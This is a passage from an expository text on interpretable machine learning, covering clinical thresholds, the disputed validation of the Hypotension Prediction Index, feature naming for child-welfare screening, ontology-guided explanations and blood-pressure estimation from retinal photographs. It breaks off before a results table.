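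A threshold inside the normal range isn't necessarily wrong. The laboratory's limit separates normal results from abnormal ones, whereas a SHAP score of zero is relative to the average prediction for these patients, who all had atrial fibrillation. The two numbers therefore need not agree. Better reasons to doubt the threshold are that the model was weak, with an AUROC of 0.667 on test patients, and that the researchers used the median to fill in the 11% of NT-proBNP values that were missing.

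The thresholds that look sensible are just as suspect. The 130 mmHg threshold matches the American definition of hypertension, yet patients above it did not relapse significantly more often than patients below it. Ma and colleagues tested six thresholds this way, and only two separated patients with significantly different relapse rates: a score of 2 on a scale of stroke risk, and 48 months since diagnosis. The researchers did not train a model on the resulting categories, so the study does not show how much accuracy would be lost by using them.

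In *Using Interpretable Machine Learning to Identify Baseline Predictive Factors of Remission*, Chaparro, Baston-Rey and colleagues (2022) rebuilt their model with thresholds derived from the model itself. They followed 439 patients with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, who were taking the drug ustekinumab. They first fitted an additive model to the exact values, with an AUROC of 0.796, and then looked for the point at which each curve began to add risk. For body mass index, this was 27. The usual clinical threshold was 17, which presumably marks malnutrition and so serves a different purpose.

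Chaparro and colleagues argue that expert thresholds suit one measurement considered alone. Once a model accounts for weight and severity, the level at which a third measurement adds risk may shift. Their own categories still weakened some predictors. With exact values, 16 patient characteristics at the start of treatment significantly predicted remission. Five of these, including haemoglobin and albumin, were no longer significant in the categorised model. The remaining 11 may also look stronger than they are, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same outcomes they then used to test them.

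Thresholds chosen from data are also unstable. When Royston and colleagues looked for the best age at which to divide the liver patients, they found 65, but 52 was almost as good. They then split the patients randomly in half 50 times and searched each half separately. In 41 of the 50 splits, the best threshold was around 52 in one half and around 65 in the other, so a patient of 60 would be "old" by one threshold and "young" by the other. Searching for the best threshold also raises the chance of a false positive from the nominal 5% to between 25% and 50%.

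### Thresholds suggested by a language model

A threshold chosen from data is often an awkward number, such as an age of 36.33. *BOOLXLLM* (Cheng, Kadıoğlu and Wang, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to suggest more natural ones. The system learns logical rules, which need every number turned into a yes-or-no condition. Cheng, Kadıoğlu and Wang tested it on a bank's telephone marketing records, to predict which customers would accept an offer. One rule predicts that a customer will accept if the call lasted more than 550 seconds, the last contact was within 100 days or the month was March.

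The language model chose "age above 35" over "age above 36.33", and a call longer than 400 seconds over one longer than 393. Cheng and colleagues report that changing 393 to 400 did not reduce predictive power. Few calls are likely to fall in that seven-second gap, so this is unsurprising. The rules they list use call thresholds of 400, 500 and 550 seconds, and all have a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for buyers and non-buyers) between 85.5% and 86.3%. The rules differ in other ways too, but many combinations of thresholds evidently do about equally well on these data, which leaves room to choose readable ones.

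Round thresholds are easier to remember, but they need not match any concept in the field. Nobody in marketing has a name for customers over 35 or calls longer than 400 seconds, so these thresholds are no closer to domain concepts than the ones they replaced. Cheng and colleagues judged interpretability by the length of the rules and the readability of the thresholds, but did not test whether users understood them better. The source of the numbers is also unclear. According to the published prompt, they told the language model to analyse each feature's distribution and use "business sense", but gave it only a list of the features. The numbers may have come from the model's general knowledge or from training text about this well-known public dataset.

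In medicine, round-number thresholds often correspond to named conditions. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that prompts a language model for "round, clinically meaningful thresholds" and gives a heart rate of at least 100 as an example, which is close to the usual definition of tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat. The prompt also sets a minimum AUROC for each proposed rule, so a familiar threshold that predicts badly should be rejected. The system then uses a second prompt to have a language model review the rule as a clinical expert. For systolic pressure, however, 130 and 140 are both round and clinically meaningful, and the instruction gives no way to choose between them.

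## Predicting low blood pressure during surgery

Blood pressure was an input to the stroke models, but during surgery it is the outcome doctors want to predict. Low blood pressure, or *hypotension*, is common under anaesthesia, and patients who have more of it are more likely to have kidney and heart injuries afterwards. The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial program, warns the anaesthetist when blood pressure is likely to fall too low. Its developers had to choose a threshold for "low" and decide how to handle pressures just above it. The second decision started a dispute over whether the index adds any information to the blood pressure reading already on the screen.

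### 140 definitions of "low"

In 2007 Bijker and colleagues found 140 definitions of hypotension during surgery in 130 articles. Some definitions used systolic pressure and others used *mean arterial pressure* (MAP), the average over the whole heartbeat. Some set a fixed limit, while others required a fall from the patient's own baseline. The researchers applied the definitions to the records of 15,509 adults who had noncardiac surgery under general anaesthesia. Depending on the definition, between 5% and 99% of the patients had hypotension. Under the most common definition, a 20% fall in systolic pressure, 93% did.

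Doctors estimate mean arterial pressure (MAP) by adding a third of the gap between systolic and diastolic pressure to the diastolic pressure, so a man at 138/86 has a MAP of about 103. If his pressure falls to 108/66 during an operation, his systolic pressure is 22% below its baseline, which counts as hypotension under the most common definition. His MAP is still 80, well above the limit of 65 that many researchers now use.

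Some evidence supports that limit. Mukkamala, Schnetz and colleagues (2025), in *Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction*, report that across the population the risk of poor outcomes grows as MAP falls further below 65 and stays there longer, though they add that no definition is universal. Maleczek, Laxar and colleagues (2024), in *Definition of clinically relevant intraoperative hypotension*, looked for the definitions that best fit patient outcomes, including death within 30 days and length of hospital stay. Even this approach may not produce a single number, since the definition that best predicts death may differ from the one that best predicts a long stay.

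### Twenty-three features of a pressure wave

During major surgery, anaesthetists often measure blood pressure through a thin tube in an artery at the wrist. For each heartbeat, the monitor draws a wave that rises steeply as the heart contracts and then falls. The index's features are quantities computed from this wave, such as MAP and the steepest rate at which the pressure rises.

Edwards Lifesciences, the company that created the index, started with 3,022 features and about 2.6 million combinations of them. The final model is a logistic regression that turns a weighted sum of 23 features into a number from 0 to 100. The monitor sounds an alarm at 85. Edwards has not published the 23 features, though MAP was one of the candidates.

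The developers defined hypotension as a MAP below 65 mmHg for at least one minute. In the 2018 paper that introduced the index, they reported that it identified 92% of hypotensive events and 92% of non-events five minutes in advance, with an AUROC of 0.97.

### Leaving out pressures between 65 and 75

In *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) thought these results were too good, noting that one published accuracy curve included an alarm level that caught more than 60% of events with almost no false alarms. In an accompanying editorial, Wijeysundera (2022) called such accuracy "arguably unlikely", because blood loss, the surgeon's movements and the anaesthetic can lower blood pressure during an operation.

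Enevoldsen and Vistisen traced the problem to how the developers had chosen their data. For each hypotensive event, the developers took the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes earlier, whatever the pressure was at that moment. For each non-event, they found a 30-minute period in which MAP stayed above 75 and took the reading in the middle. Every non-event reading was therefore above 75, so in these data a reading below 75 was always followed by hypotension.

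The following invented example shows the effect on the simplest possible predictor, an alarm that sounds whenever MAP is below 75.

| | All readings | Readings kept by the selection |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75, hypotension follows | 300 | 300 |
| Below 75, no hypotension | 700 | 0 |
| 75 or above, hypotension follows | 100 | 100 |
| 75 or above, no hypotension | 8,900 | 6,000 |
| Events with an alarm | 75% | 75% |
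| Non-events without an alarm | 93% | 100% |
| Alarms followed by hypotension | 30% | 100% |

The alarm is wrong 70% of the time in the operating theatre but makes no errors in the test. Enevoldsen and Vistisen simulated the same kind of selection and got an accuracy curve with the same lopsided shape as the published one.

The developers left out what they called a "grey zone" of pressures between 65 and 75. They argued that an alarm followed by a pressure in this range is not an important error and might even help the patient. Mukkamala and colleagues also think the grey zone makes sense, because some patients' organs may get too little blood at pressures slightly above 65. Excluding it is a reasonable way to treat borderline cases of a vague term. If an alarm sounds and the patient's MAP falls from 85 to 68, experts could disagree about whether the alarm was right.

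But the argument covers only borderline outcomes, and the developers also removed borderline starting points. If a patient's MAP recovers from 70 to 85 without falling below 65, the outcome is not borderline, yet the developers still discarded the reading of 70, which would have counted as a false alarm. Enevoldsen and Vistisen accept that researchers may leave out outcomes between 65 and 75 if they do not restrict the earlier readings.

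The selection could also have affected the model, because the developers applied it to the training data as well as the test data. If a MAP below 75 predicts hypotension perfectly in the training data, the other features can only make the prediction worse in that range. Enevoldsen and Vistisen therefore suspect that the index learned to rely almost entirely on MAP. They could not inspect the model, so they present this as speculation.

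They also reviewed eight later validation studies. Three selected non-events as the developers had, and three others had similarly lopsided curves but did not explain how they chose non-events. In one study, Ranucci and colleagues took readings before both events and non-events and found an AUROC of only 0.768, but this estimate is imprecise because the study had just 77 hypotensive events.

### The index against mean arterial pressure

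An anaesthetist can already see the patient's MAP, so the index is useful only if it predicts better than MAP does. The 2018 paper instead compared it with the change in MAP over a few minutes, which is a poor predictor. *Ability of an Arterial Waveform Analysis–Derived Hypotension Prediction Index* (Davies, Vistisen and colleagues, 2020) compared the index with MAP itself and reported a clear advantage for the index, with an AUROC of 0.926 against 0.807. Two of the co-authors worked for Edwards, and a third, Vistisen, later criticised the index. He and Enevoldsen point out that the index's curve in that study has the lopsided shape and MAP's does not, and that the methods section is not detailed enough to explain why.

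Later studies did not find this advantage. *The hypotension prediction index is equally effective*, a study of 100 patients by Mulder and colleagues, found that the index predicted hypotension as well as several MAP thresholds did. According to Mukkamala and colleagues, the index had an AUROC near 0.9, but hypotension followed only 31.9% of its alarms within five minutes.

Davies and other researchers who had developed or first tested the index then reanalysed data from 2,022 patients. They tested it backwards from known events and forwards from each reading to what happened next. The AUROC was above 0.9 both ways, which suggests that the original selection inflated this measure less than the critics feared. But fewer than 30% of alarms near the standard level of 85 were correct, and MAP alone did about as well as the index. Mukkamala and colleagues conclude from the two studies that an alarm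 at a MAP of 72 or 73 catches about the same share of events as the index at 85 and correctly classifies about the same share of non-events.

A predictor with an AUROC above 0.9 can still give mostly false alarms, because hypotension is uncommon at any given moment. If hypotension follows 5% of readings, and the predictor classifies 90% of both events and non-events correctly, then 1,000 readings produce 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so 32% of its alarms are correct.

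There was already reason to expect this result. In a 2009 competition to predict hypotension in intensive care, the winning entries simply used the latest MAP readings. They correctly classified about 80% of both events and non-events fifteen minutes ahead.

Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) partly defend the index in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*. They analysed 448 hypotensive events in 91 patients. They tested both the alarm at 85 and the monitor's more urgent warning, a pop-up that appears once the index has stayed at 85 or above for 40 seconds.

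| Alarm | Average warning (minutes) | Events missed | Alarms followed by hypotension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or above | 2.39 | 1.1% | 30.6% |
| MAP below 72 | 2.23 | 0.8% | 27.3% |
| Index at 85 or above for 40 seconds | 2.59 | 1.1% | 55.6% |
| MAP below 72 for 40 seconds | No difference from the index | 0.5% | 50.2% |

The pop-up is right about twice as often as an ordinary MAP alarm, which would spare patients unnecessary drugs. But most of the improvement comes from waiting 40 seconds, and a MAP alarm with the same delay comes within about 5 percentage points of the pop-up. Rellum and colleagues report margins of error of about 0.2 points on these percentages, which is too small for a study of this size. A rate of 55.6% and 448 events imply roughly 800 alarms, so the margin should be at least 3 points, and the 5-point gap may be due to chance.

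Rellum and colleagues nevertheless prefer the index for now, because current monitors don't offer a MAP alarm with a 40-second delay, nobody has tested such an alarm in a trial, and the index shows how urgent a warning is. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, still hold that the selection may have forced the index to learn almost entirely from MAP. BD's *Acumen HPI software bibliography*, the seller's list of supporting research, includes the 2018 paper and the 2020 comparison.

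### Trials

Several randomised trials have found less hypotension when anaesthetists use the index. In one trial, described by Mukkamala and colleagues, patients had a median of 8 minutes of hypotension with the index and a treatment protocol, compared with 33 minutes with standard care. A trial of 214 patients found no difference, but staff acted on only about half the alarms. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, a trial of 99 patients by Tsoumpa and colleagues, found less hypotension but also more time with a MAP above 100, which suggests that some treatment was excessive.

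The largest of these trials measured harm to patients instead of blood pressure. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, randomised 917 patients at 28 hospitals. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of the index group and 7.0% of the standard-care group. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk was 0.54 to 1.49, so the trial does not rule out a substantial benefit or harm. The researchers did not record blood pressure during the operations or how closely doctors followed the protocol, so the result cannot show whether the index failed to prevent hypotension or prevented it without protecting the kidneys.

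These trials also cannot settle the dispute about MAP, because their control groups received usual care. Enevoldsen and Vistisen note that an ordinary alarm at a MAP of 75 might also have made doctors more attentive and reduced hypotension. *Comparison of Intraoperative Hypotension Outcomes with and Without Hypotension Prediction Index Tool*, by Francis, Kamath and colleagues, is the published protocol for a further trial, in patients having brain tumours removed.

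### What a list of features would tell the anaesthetist

Suppose Edwards published the 23 features and showed their SHAP scores with every alarm. If the index mostly reflects the current MAP, the anaesthetist would see many reasons for an alarm that really had only one, the MAP itself.

This can happen even if MAP is not among the features. In an invented example, a model's log odds of hypotension rise by 0.1 for each 1 mmHg drop in systolic pressure and by 0.2 for each 1 mmHg drop in diastolic pressure. The average patient is at 120/75 and this patient is at 95/59. SHAP gives +2.5 to systolic pressure and +3.2 to diastolic pressure, which look like two separate warnings. But MAP is a third of the systolic pressure plus two-thirds of the diastolic pressure, so the model is in effect multiplying MAP by −0.3. This patient's MAP is 71 instead of 90, which accounts for the total of 5.7.

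The list could do more harm when it includes features that describe the wave's shape. An anaesthetist who reads that a slow rise in pressure contributed to the alarm may suspect a weak heartbeat and give a drug to strengthen it. If the feature is in the model only because it tends to fall along with MAP, it is weak evidence about the cause, and the patient may need fluid instead. A more accurate, though less impressive, explanation would be "MAP is 71, and about three in ten such alarms are followed by hypotension."

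The index's developers hoped to learn about physiology from the features. In 2018 one of them, Maxime Cannesson, told R&D World that "we can potentially reverse engineer this statistical association" to understand hypotension better. If Enevoldsen and Vistisen are right, reverse engineering would largely recover the cutoff of 75 that the developers had used to select the data.

The monitor also helps doctors look for causes, but it does this with measurements separate from the index. In the trial by Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues, doctors looked at four of these when the index rose above 80, including how much the volume of blood pumped varies from beat to beat and how strongly the blood vessels resist the flow. Anaesthetists use these concepts, which can guide the choice between fluid and drugs. The measurements do not explain why the index rose, though a doctor who sees them next to an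 alarm could easily assume that they do.

The evidence that the index largely restates MAP is strong but indirect. The two move together almost perfectly, which is better evidence than equal accuracy, since two predictors can be right equally often for different reasons. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (2025) cites a study of 100 patients in which the rank correlation between the index and the current MAP was −0.99, so sorting the readings by one almost sorts them by the other in reverse. Mukkamala and colleagues add that the same 23 features work for both an arterial line and a finger cuff, although the two produce waves of very different shapes. Sarhadi, Hamman and Avila, in *Hypotension prediction index*, found AUROCs of 0.883 and 0.860 with the two methods at five minutes, as one would expect if the average pressure matters most.

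But Rellum and colleagues found that the same index value can occur at a range of MAPs, perhaps because the model responds to other changes in the wave. They also argue that a correlation between the index and MAP can hide useful advance warning, if the index rises a minute before MAP falls. And a correlation across all pressures is weak evidence of how the index performs in the narrow band just above 65, where a doctor most needs help. A better test would take only readings with a MAP of, say, 72 and check whether hypotension follows more often when the index is higher. Researchers could also feed the monitor artificial waves with the same MAP but different shapes and measure how much the index changes.

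## Naming features in the vocabulary of a field

Edwards keeps the features of its hypotension index secret, so anaesthetists cannot tell whether they would understand them. Child-welfare screeners in Colorado could see every feature of the model they used, described in ordinary English, but many of the descriptions still confused them. To reduce this confusion, researchers have tried rewording and regrouping features until users recognise them, or linking each feature to a formal vocabulary of the field. Both approaches require somebody to decide which term a feature belongs under.

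### Child-welfare screeners and 461 features

Screeners at American child protection agencies decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year's work with 19 social workers and supervisors in a county that was introducing a model to help with this decision. A team of screeners discusses each report for five to ten minutes and spends much of that time weighing risk factors against protective ones. The model gives them a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. It calculates the score from a weighted sum of 461 features, such as ages, earlier reports and court cases.

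The researchers built a tool that shows the SHAP scores behind each prediction, and 13 screeners tried it on real case descriptions paired with synthetic data. In 92% of 73 case reviews, they marked the list of scores as helpful. Most of their confusion came from the features:

- Yes-or-no features appeared as a statement followed by "true" or "false", such as "role of child is sibling: FALSE".
- The child's age appeared both as a number and as a series of yes-or-no features, such as "child is less than 1 year old". One of these could have a large score while the age itself had almost none.
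- Two parents' missing dates of birth lowered the risk, which one screener could not imagine was "protective".

The researchers solved the first problem by rewording, so the tool now shows "child does not have siblings". For the second, they merged the age features into one category and added up their SHAP scores. If age in years scores +0.1, "less than 1 year old" +1.2 and the other age groups −0.2 in total (invented figures), the screener sees one line, "Age: under 1 year, +1.1".

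Rewording the statement about dates of birth could not help, because the screener had understood it and rejected it. Perhaps the agency has incomplete records for families it has had little contact with, and those families rarely have their children removed. If so, the feature helps predict removal but doesn't protect anybody from it.

One change of wording may have introduced an error. Data scientists use "positive contribution" for a feature that raises the risk score, but to a screener it sounds like good news, so the tool uses the screeners' terms, "risk factors" and "protective factors". In the researchers' example, a child's two past referrals lower the score because the average referred child has more. MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* makes the same point about three referrals. The tool's labels therefore imply that being reported for abuse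 twice protects a child, which it does not. "Fewer past referrals than average" would be a more accurate label, though a less natural one.

The study also does not show whether better wording leads to better decisions. It measured reported helpfulness and trust, and the synthetic data had no real outcomes. The screeners' most common reason for trusting a score was that it agreed with their own intuition, which is weak evidence that they learned anything from it.

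### Ten properties of a feature

The screening features would have passed the usual tests of interpretability because people had chosen them and described them in plain language. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found that only 30 gave any definition or measure of them. It proposed a more detailed taxonomy based on the screening project and four others.

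| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Correlates with the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed |
| Model-compatible | In a format the model accepts | Yes-or-no columns in place of a category |
| Model-ready | In the final form used for training | Standardised age |
| Readable | Free of unfamiliar codes | "Mother is missing date of birth", not "M_miss_DOB" |
| Human-worded | Phrased as users would phrase it | "The child has no siblings" |
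| Understandable | A real quantity that users can reason about | Humidity, but not its logarithm |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to link it to the outcome | Parents' missing dates of birth fail this test |
| Abstract concept | Combines several features under a term users know | "Participation" in an online course |
| Trackable | Linked to the raw data behind it | Average heart rate, shown with the recording |
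| Simulatable | Users could recalculate it | "Test grade over time" fails, as it names no formula |

Developers mainly need features to be predictive, compatible and model-ready, while people making decisions are more likely to need them to be readable, human-worded and understandable. Standardising age, for example, helps some models learn, but a value such as "age: −0.8" is not useful to a social worker.

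Different fields also need different granularity. Clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery wanted to see the original heart-rate signal, because an average could hide an abnormal stretch. People who run online courses preferred to have hours of video watched and homework attempts merged into "participation". The taxonomy therefore does not rank features from less to more interpretable, and developers have to find out which properties their users need.

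Zytek and colleagues point out that standard software can turn a category into yes-or-no columns but often has no function for turning them back. *Pyreal* (2023) describes a program that makes such conversions for explanations. The developers have used the program in child-welfare screening and wind-turbine monitoring.

The researchers also retrained the screening model using only features that met their definitions. *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models* (Zewe, 2022) quotes Zytek as calling the loss of performance "almost negligible". She gave no figure, and the taxonomy paper does not report the test. The claim is plausible for this model because many of its features had weights at or near zero and others, like the several versions of age, largely repeated one another. The same assumption would be riskier for a model with a few features that each carry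 separate information.

### Subsumption and diagnosis codes

The researchers had to learn the screeners' vocabulary from interviews and observation. Medicine already has formal vocabularies, or *ontologies*. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, explain that an ontology describes a field's concepts and the relations among them in a logical language. Its core is a hierarchy that runs from general concepts to specific ones.

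The relation that forms the hierarchy is *subsumption*. One concept subsumes another if everything that falls under the second must also fall under the first. In a small medical hierarchy, with ⊑ meaning "is subsumed by",

stage 1 hypertension ⊑ hypertension ⊑ cardiovascular disease.

Every patient with stage 1 hypertension therefore has cardiovascular disease, but not every patient with cardiovascular disease has stage 1 hypertension. Software can move up the hierarchy by replacing a term with a more general one, and the description loses some detail but stays true. Moving down requires more data about the patient. Confalonieri and Guizzardi suggest using such hierarchies to make an explanation more general or more specific for different readers.

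Suppose a model uses diagnosis codes as features to predict how long patients will stay in hospital. It adds 0.3 days for I10 (hypertension), 0.4 for I25 (chronic heart disease caused by poor blood supply) and 0.3 for I48 (irregular rhythms of the upper heart chambers). A manager planning beds might find these codes too fine and prefer one line, "cardiovascular disease, +1.0 days". A doctor reviewing the patient's tablets may want to know whether the hypertension is stage 1 or stage 2, but I10 is too coarse to show this. Patients at both stages have the same code, so no ontology can recover the stage without a blood pressure reading.

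Even with the reading, somebody still has to choose a threshold, because the hierarchy relates concepts only to one another and contains no measurements.

### Steering a decision tree towards general concepts

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, used subsumption to choose the features in an explanation. Their program, Trepan Reloaded, extends Trepan, a program from the 1990s that approximates a neural network with a decision tree. It works as follows:

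1. The researchers train a neural network, write an ontology of the field and match the network's features to concepts in it.
2. The program gives the network real and artificial cases and records its answers.
3. At each branch of the tree, the program calculates every feature's *information gain*, or how much splitting the cases by that feature reduces uncertainty about the network's answer.
4. It multiplies each gain by a weight that is larger for more general concepts, and splits on the feature with the highest result.

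The uncertainty in a set of cases S is its entropy, H(S) = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of cases with each answer. If the network outputs "disease" for half the cases, the entropy is 1. A feature that separates the two halves perfectly has a gain of 1, and an irrelevant feature has a gain of 0.

For the weight, the program counts the concepts that a feature's concept subsumes. If there are n of them, out of N in the whole ontology, then

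adjusted gain = gain × log n / log N.

The count n includes the concept itself and an empty concept, which logicians treat as a special case of every concept. In a hypothetical ontology of 16 concepts, cardiovascular disease covers hypertension, its two stages and three other diseases. The gains below are invented.

| Feature | Gain | n | Weight | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 hypertension | 0.20 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
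| Hypertension | 0.16 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.080 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.075 |

The original Trepan would split on stage 2 hypertension, while Trepan Reloaded splits on the more general concept of hypertension. Trepan Reloaded does not split on cardiovascular disease, the most general concept, because that concept separates the cases too poorly.

The weights depend on how much detail the ontology's editors have added. If they add four more kinds of heart disease, N rises to 20 and n for cardiovascular disease rises to 12. The adjusted gain for cardiovascular disease becomes 0.083 and hypertension's falls to 0.074, so the tree splits on cardiovascular disease instead, even though the patients and the network are the same.

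### Easier trees without credit history

To test whether people understand the new trees better, Confalonieri and colleagues trained one network on loan applications and another on heart-disease records. They extracted small, medium and large trees from each network, with and without an ontology, for a total of 12. The 63 participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. Thirty-four worked with the loan trees and 29 with the heart trees, without knowing which trees used an ontology.

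| Task | Correct, Trepan | Correct, Trepan Reloaded | Seconds, Trepan | Seconds, Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 | 24 |
| Judge a statement about the tree | 78% | 90% | 28 | 21 |
| Find an action that would change the decision | 49% | 67% | 117 | 58 |

Participants also rated the ontology trees as easier to understand. When classifying cases, they gave them 4.50 out of 5, compared with 4.06 for the other trees. The ontology trees were slightly simpler in shape, but the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

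The improvement is large, but it rests on six pairs of trees. The statistical analysis accounts for differences between participants but not between trees, so it probably overstates the certainty that the result would hold for new trees. The participants were not recruited as doctors or loan officers. General concepts may well be easier for the public, but a cardiologist could find "heart disease" less informative than a specific diagnosis.

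A more serious concern is that the trees leave out any feature without a concept in the ontology, because the program gives it an adjusted gain of zero. The researchers' loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so neither could appear in the new loan trees, although both were available to the original Trepan. The small ontology tree uses gender first, and a reader could easily conclude that gender matters most to the network. Gender comes first partly because it is a more general concept in the ontology than being married or self-employed.

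Confalonieri and colleagues measured *fidelity*, the share of cases on which the tree and the network agree. It fell only from 92.75% to 92.64% for loans and from 89.25% to 88.17% for heart disease. The heart disease figures would fit a test set of 93 patients, in which case the tree and the network disagreed on just one more patient. But fidelity counts matching answers even when the reasons for them differ. If a network approves 90% of applicants, a tree that approves everyone has 90% fidelity but explains none of the refusals.

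In the third task, participants read that a man with three children was ineligible for a loan, and had to say what he could do about it. An answer counted as correct if it followed from the tree. If the network had rejected him because of his credit history, a participant could quickly give a "correct" answer that would not help him get the loan.

### Measuring where an ontology does harm

An ontology can also guide a model's training, in the hope that a model with few examples of a rare disease can learn from related diseases in the same branch. *Quantifying Domain-Application Knowledge Mismatch in Ontology-Guided Machine Learning* (Bielski, Witterauf and colleagues, 2024) measures how often the ontology makes predictions worse instead. For each concept in the data, such as a species or a diagnosis code, it compares a model that uses the ontology with one that does not. If the ontology makes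 predictions for a concept worse, the part of the ontology connected with that concept counts as harmful. The mismatch is the share of parts that are harmful. If predictions get worse for 73 of 292 concepts, the mismatch is 25%, even if the model improves overall.

The image experiments used existing models that recognise butterflies, birds, and vegetables and fruit. The patient experiments used new models trained on the diagnosis codes in MIMIC-III, a version of the Boston intensive-care database, with ICD-9, an older edition of the International Classification of Diseases, as the ontology. These models predicted either whether heart disease or diabetes would be among the diagnoses at a patient's next visit, or all the diagnoses at that visit. The table gives the results for the larger patient models.

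| Task | Accuracy without ontology | Accuracy with ontology | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 84.8% | 85.8% | 25.5% |
| Birds | 85.2% | 88.1% | 16.5% |
| Vegetables and fruit | 86.3% | 88.8% | 40.2% |
| Heart disease | 79.7% | 81.3% | 20.1% |
| Diabetes | 85.7% | 90.3% | 11.5% |
| All diagnoses at next visit | 66.2% | 71.3% | 29.7% |

Accuracy rose in every test, but up to 40% of concepts did worse, with the highest figure coming from vegetables and fruit. Across all the patient tests, including those with smaller models, mismatch ranged from 4.7% to 29.7%. Because each patient has many codes, a few harmful codes can affect many records. In the heart-disease test, a fifth of the codes affected 79% of the data.

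Some of these declines are probably chance. Suppose an ontology has no effect, each species has 30 test images, and two models independently classify 85% of them correctly. Each model would do worse than the other on about 43% of species. Real models share many of their errors, so fewer species would differ by luck. But the measure counts any decline as harm, however small. The image results also come from a single trained model for each dataset, while the patient results are averaged over five runs.

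Bielski and colleagues looked at the ten codes with the worst accuracy scores in the next-visit test and found plausible faults in ICD-9. Five of the ten concerned drugs, but ICD-9 puts them in three branches, for poisoning, external causes of injury and mental disorders, with no common ancestor below the top. A model guided by the hierarchy would therefore treat cocaine dependence and poisoning by a stimulant as unrelated. Other categories are too broad, such as injuries to "other and unspecified nerves". ICD-9 also sorts drug dependence first by drug and then by whether use is continuous, episodic or in remission, although the second distinction may be more useful for predicting the next visit. The researchers have not yet tested whether these faults caused the errors, which would require repairing the hierarchy and retraining the model.

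Mismatch in this sense concerns prediction, and a category that makes predictions worse may still be useful in an explanation. The researchers suggest that whether an injury was self-inflicted may matter less for predicting the next visit than whether it was a cut or a poisoning. But to a psychiatrist, self-harm may be the most important fact in the record.

### Who decides where a feature belongs

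Someone has to match features to concepts before Trepan Reloaded can run. For the user study, Confalonieri and colleagues wrote both ontologies themselves, with 28 concepts for loans and 29 for heart disease, so they decided which features could appear in an explanation. They suggest that software might one day match features to large public vocabularies automatically. That would save labour, but a feature and a concept with the same name may not mean the same thing.

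The meaning of "cardiovascular disease", for example, varies between sources. The International Classification of Diseases lists hypertension among diseases of the circulatory system, which supports the small hierarchy above. But the term must have a narrower meaning in the American guideline, which recommends that some patients at 130/80 or above try lifestyle changes before medication. If hypertension counted as cardiovascular disease, all of them would qualify for medication immediately. A program that matched the two terms by name could report that a patient with mild hypertension and no other illness "has cardiovascular disease", and a doctor might reasonably prescribe a drug that the guideline does not yet recommend.

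In *Integrating Human Knowledge for Explainable AI*, Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025) leave it to experts in the field to restructure the raw data into more meaningful features before training, using visual tools. The researchers report that, in tests on COVID-19 incidence and ship movements, the resulting models fit expert reasoning better. As in the stroke study, the explanations match the model's calculations, but a poor category can make the model less accurate as well as harder to understand.

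Whoever groups the features can also hide a feature's effect, deliberately or by accident. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that rates people as more likely to reoffend if they are black, and a developer who files race under "socioeconomic factors". Suppose race adds 0.9 to a defendant's score and his income subtracts 0.7. The explanation would show "socioeconomic factors, +0.2". The arithmetic is correct and the words are familiar, but a judge would not see that race had the largest effect. She could detect this only if the explanation let her expand the category to see each feature's score.

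## Retinal photographs and the signs doctors name

Developers could reword and regroup the child-welfare features because each one already meant something. An image model's input features are the colours of single pixels, which mean nothing on their own, so researchers have to find out whether the network has combined them into anything a doctor would recognise. Several have tried this with photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A camera can photograph its blood vessels from outside the body, and doctors have names for what goes wrong with them. *Research progress in deep learning-based fundus image analysis* lists several effects of high blood pressure, including narrowed arteries, bleeding, microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls) and cotton wool spots (pale patches of damaged nerve fibres).

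### Estimating blood pressure from the eye

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to estimate age, sex, smoking and other risk factors. The blood pressure data came only from UK Biobank, a British health study, which provided 48,101 patients for training and 12,026 for testing. The estimates of systolic pressure were wrong by 11.35 mmHg on average (the abstract gives 11.23). Predicting the average pressure for every patient would have given an average error of 14.57 mmHg, so using the photographs reduced the error by about 22%.

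An average error of 11 mmHg is larger than the American range for stage 1 hypertension, which runs from 130 to 139. If the errors follow a bell curve, a patient whose estimate is 138 has about a one in four chance of having a true pressure in that range. The estimates also stopped rising once the true pressure passed about 150, so they are least useful for the patients in most danger.

Later studies have not clearly improved on this. *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* (Gerrits, Elen and colleagues, 2020) used four photographs from each of 3,000 people in Qatar. *Vision transformer-based stratification of pre/diabetic and pre/hypertensive patients from retinal photographs* (Pushpanathan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained a newer kind of network on British and Singaporean data. *The German National Cohort* (Roa, Beuse and colleagues, 2026) compared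 seven networks on photographs from about 45,000 Germans. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in systolic pressure that the estimates account for.

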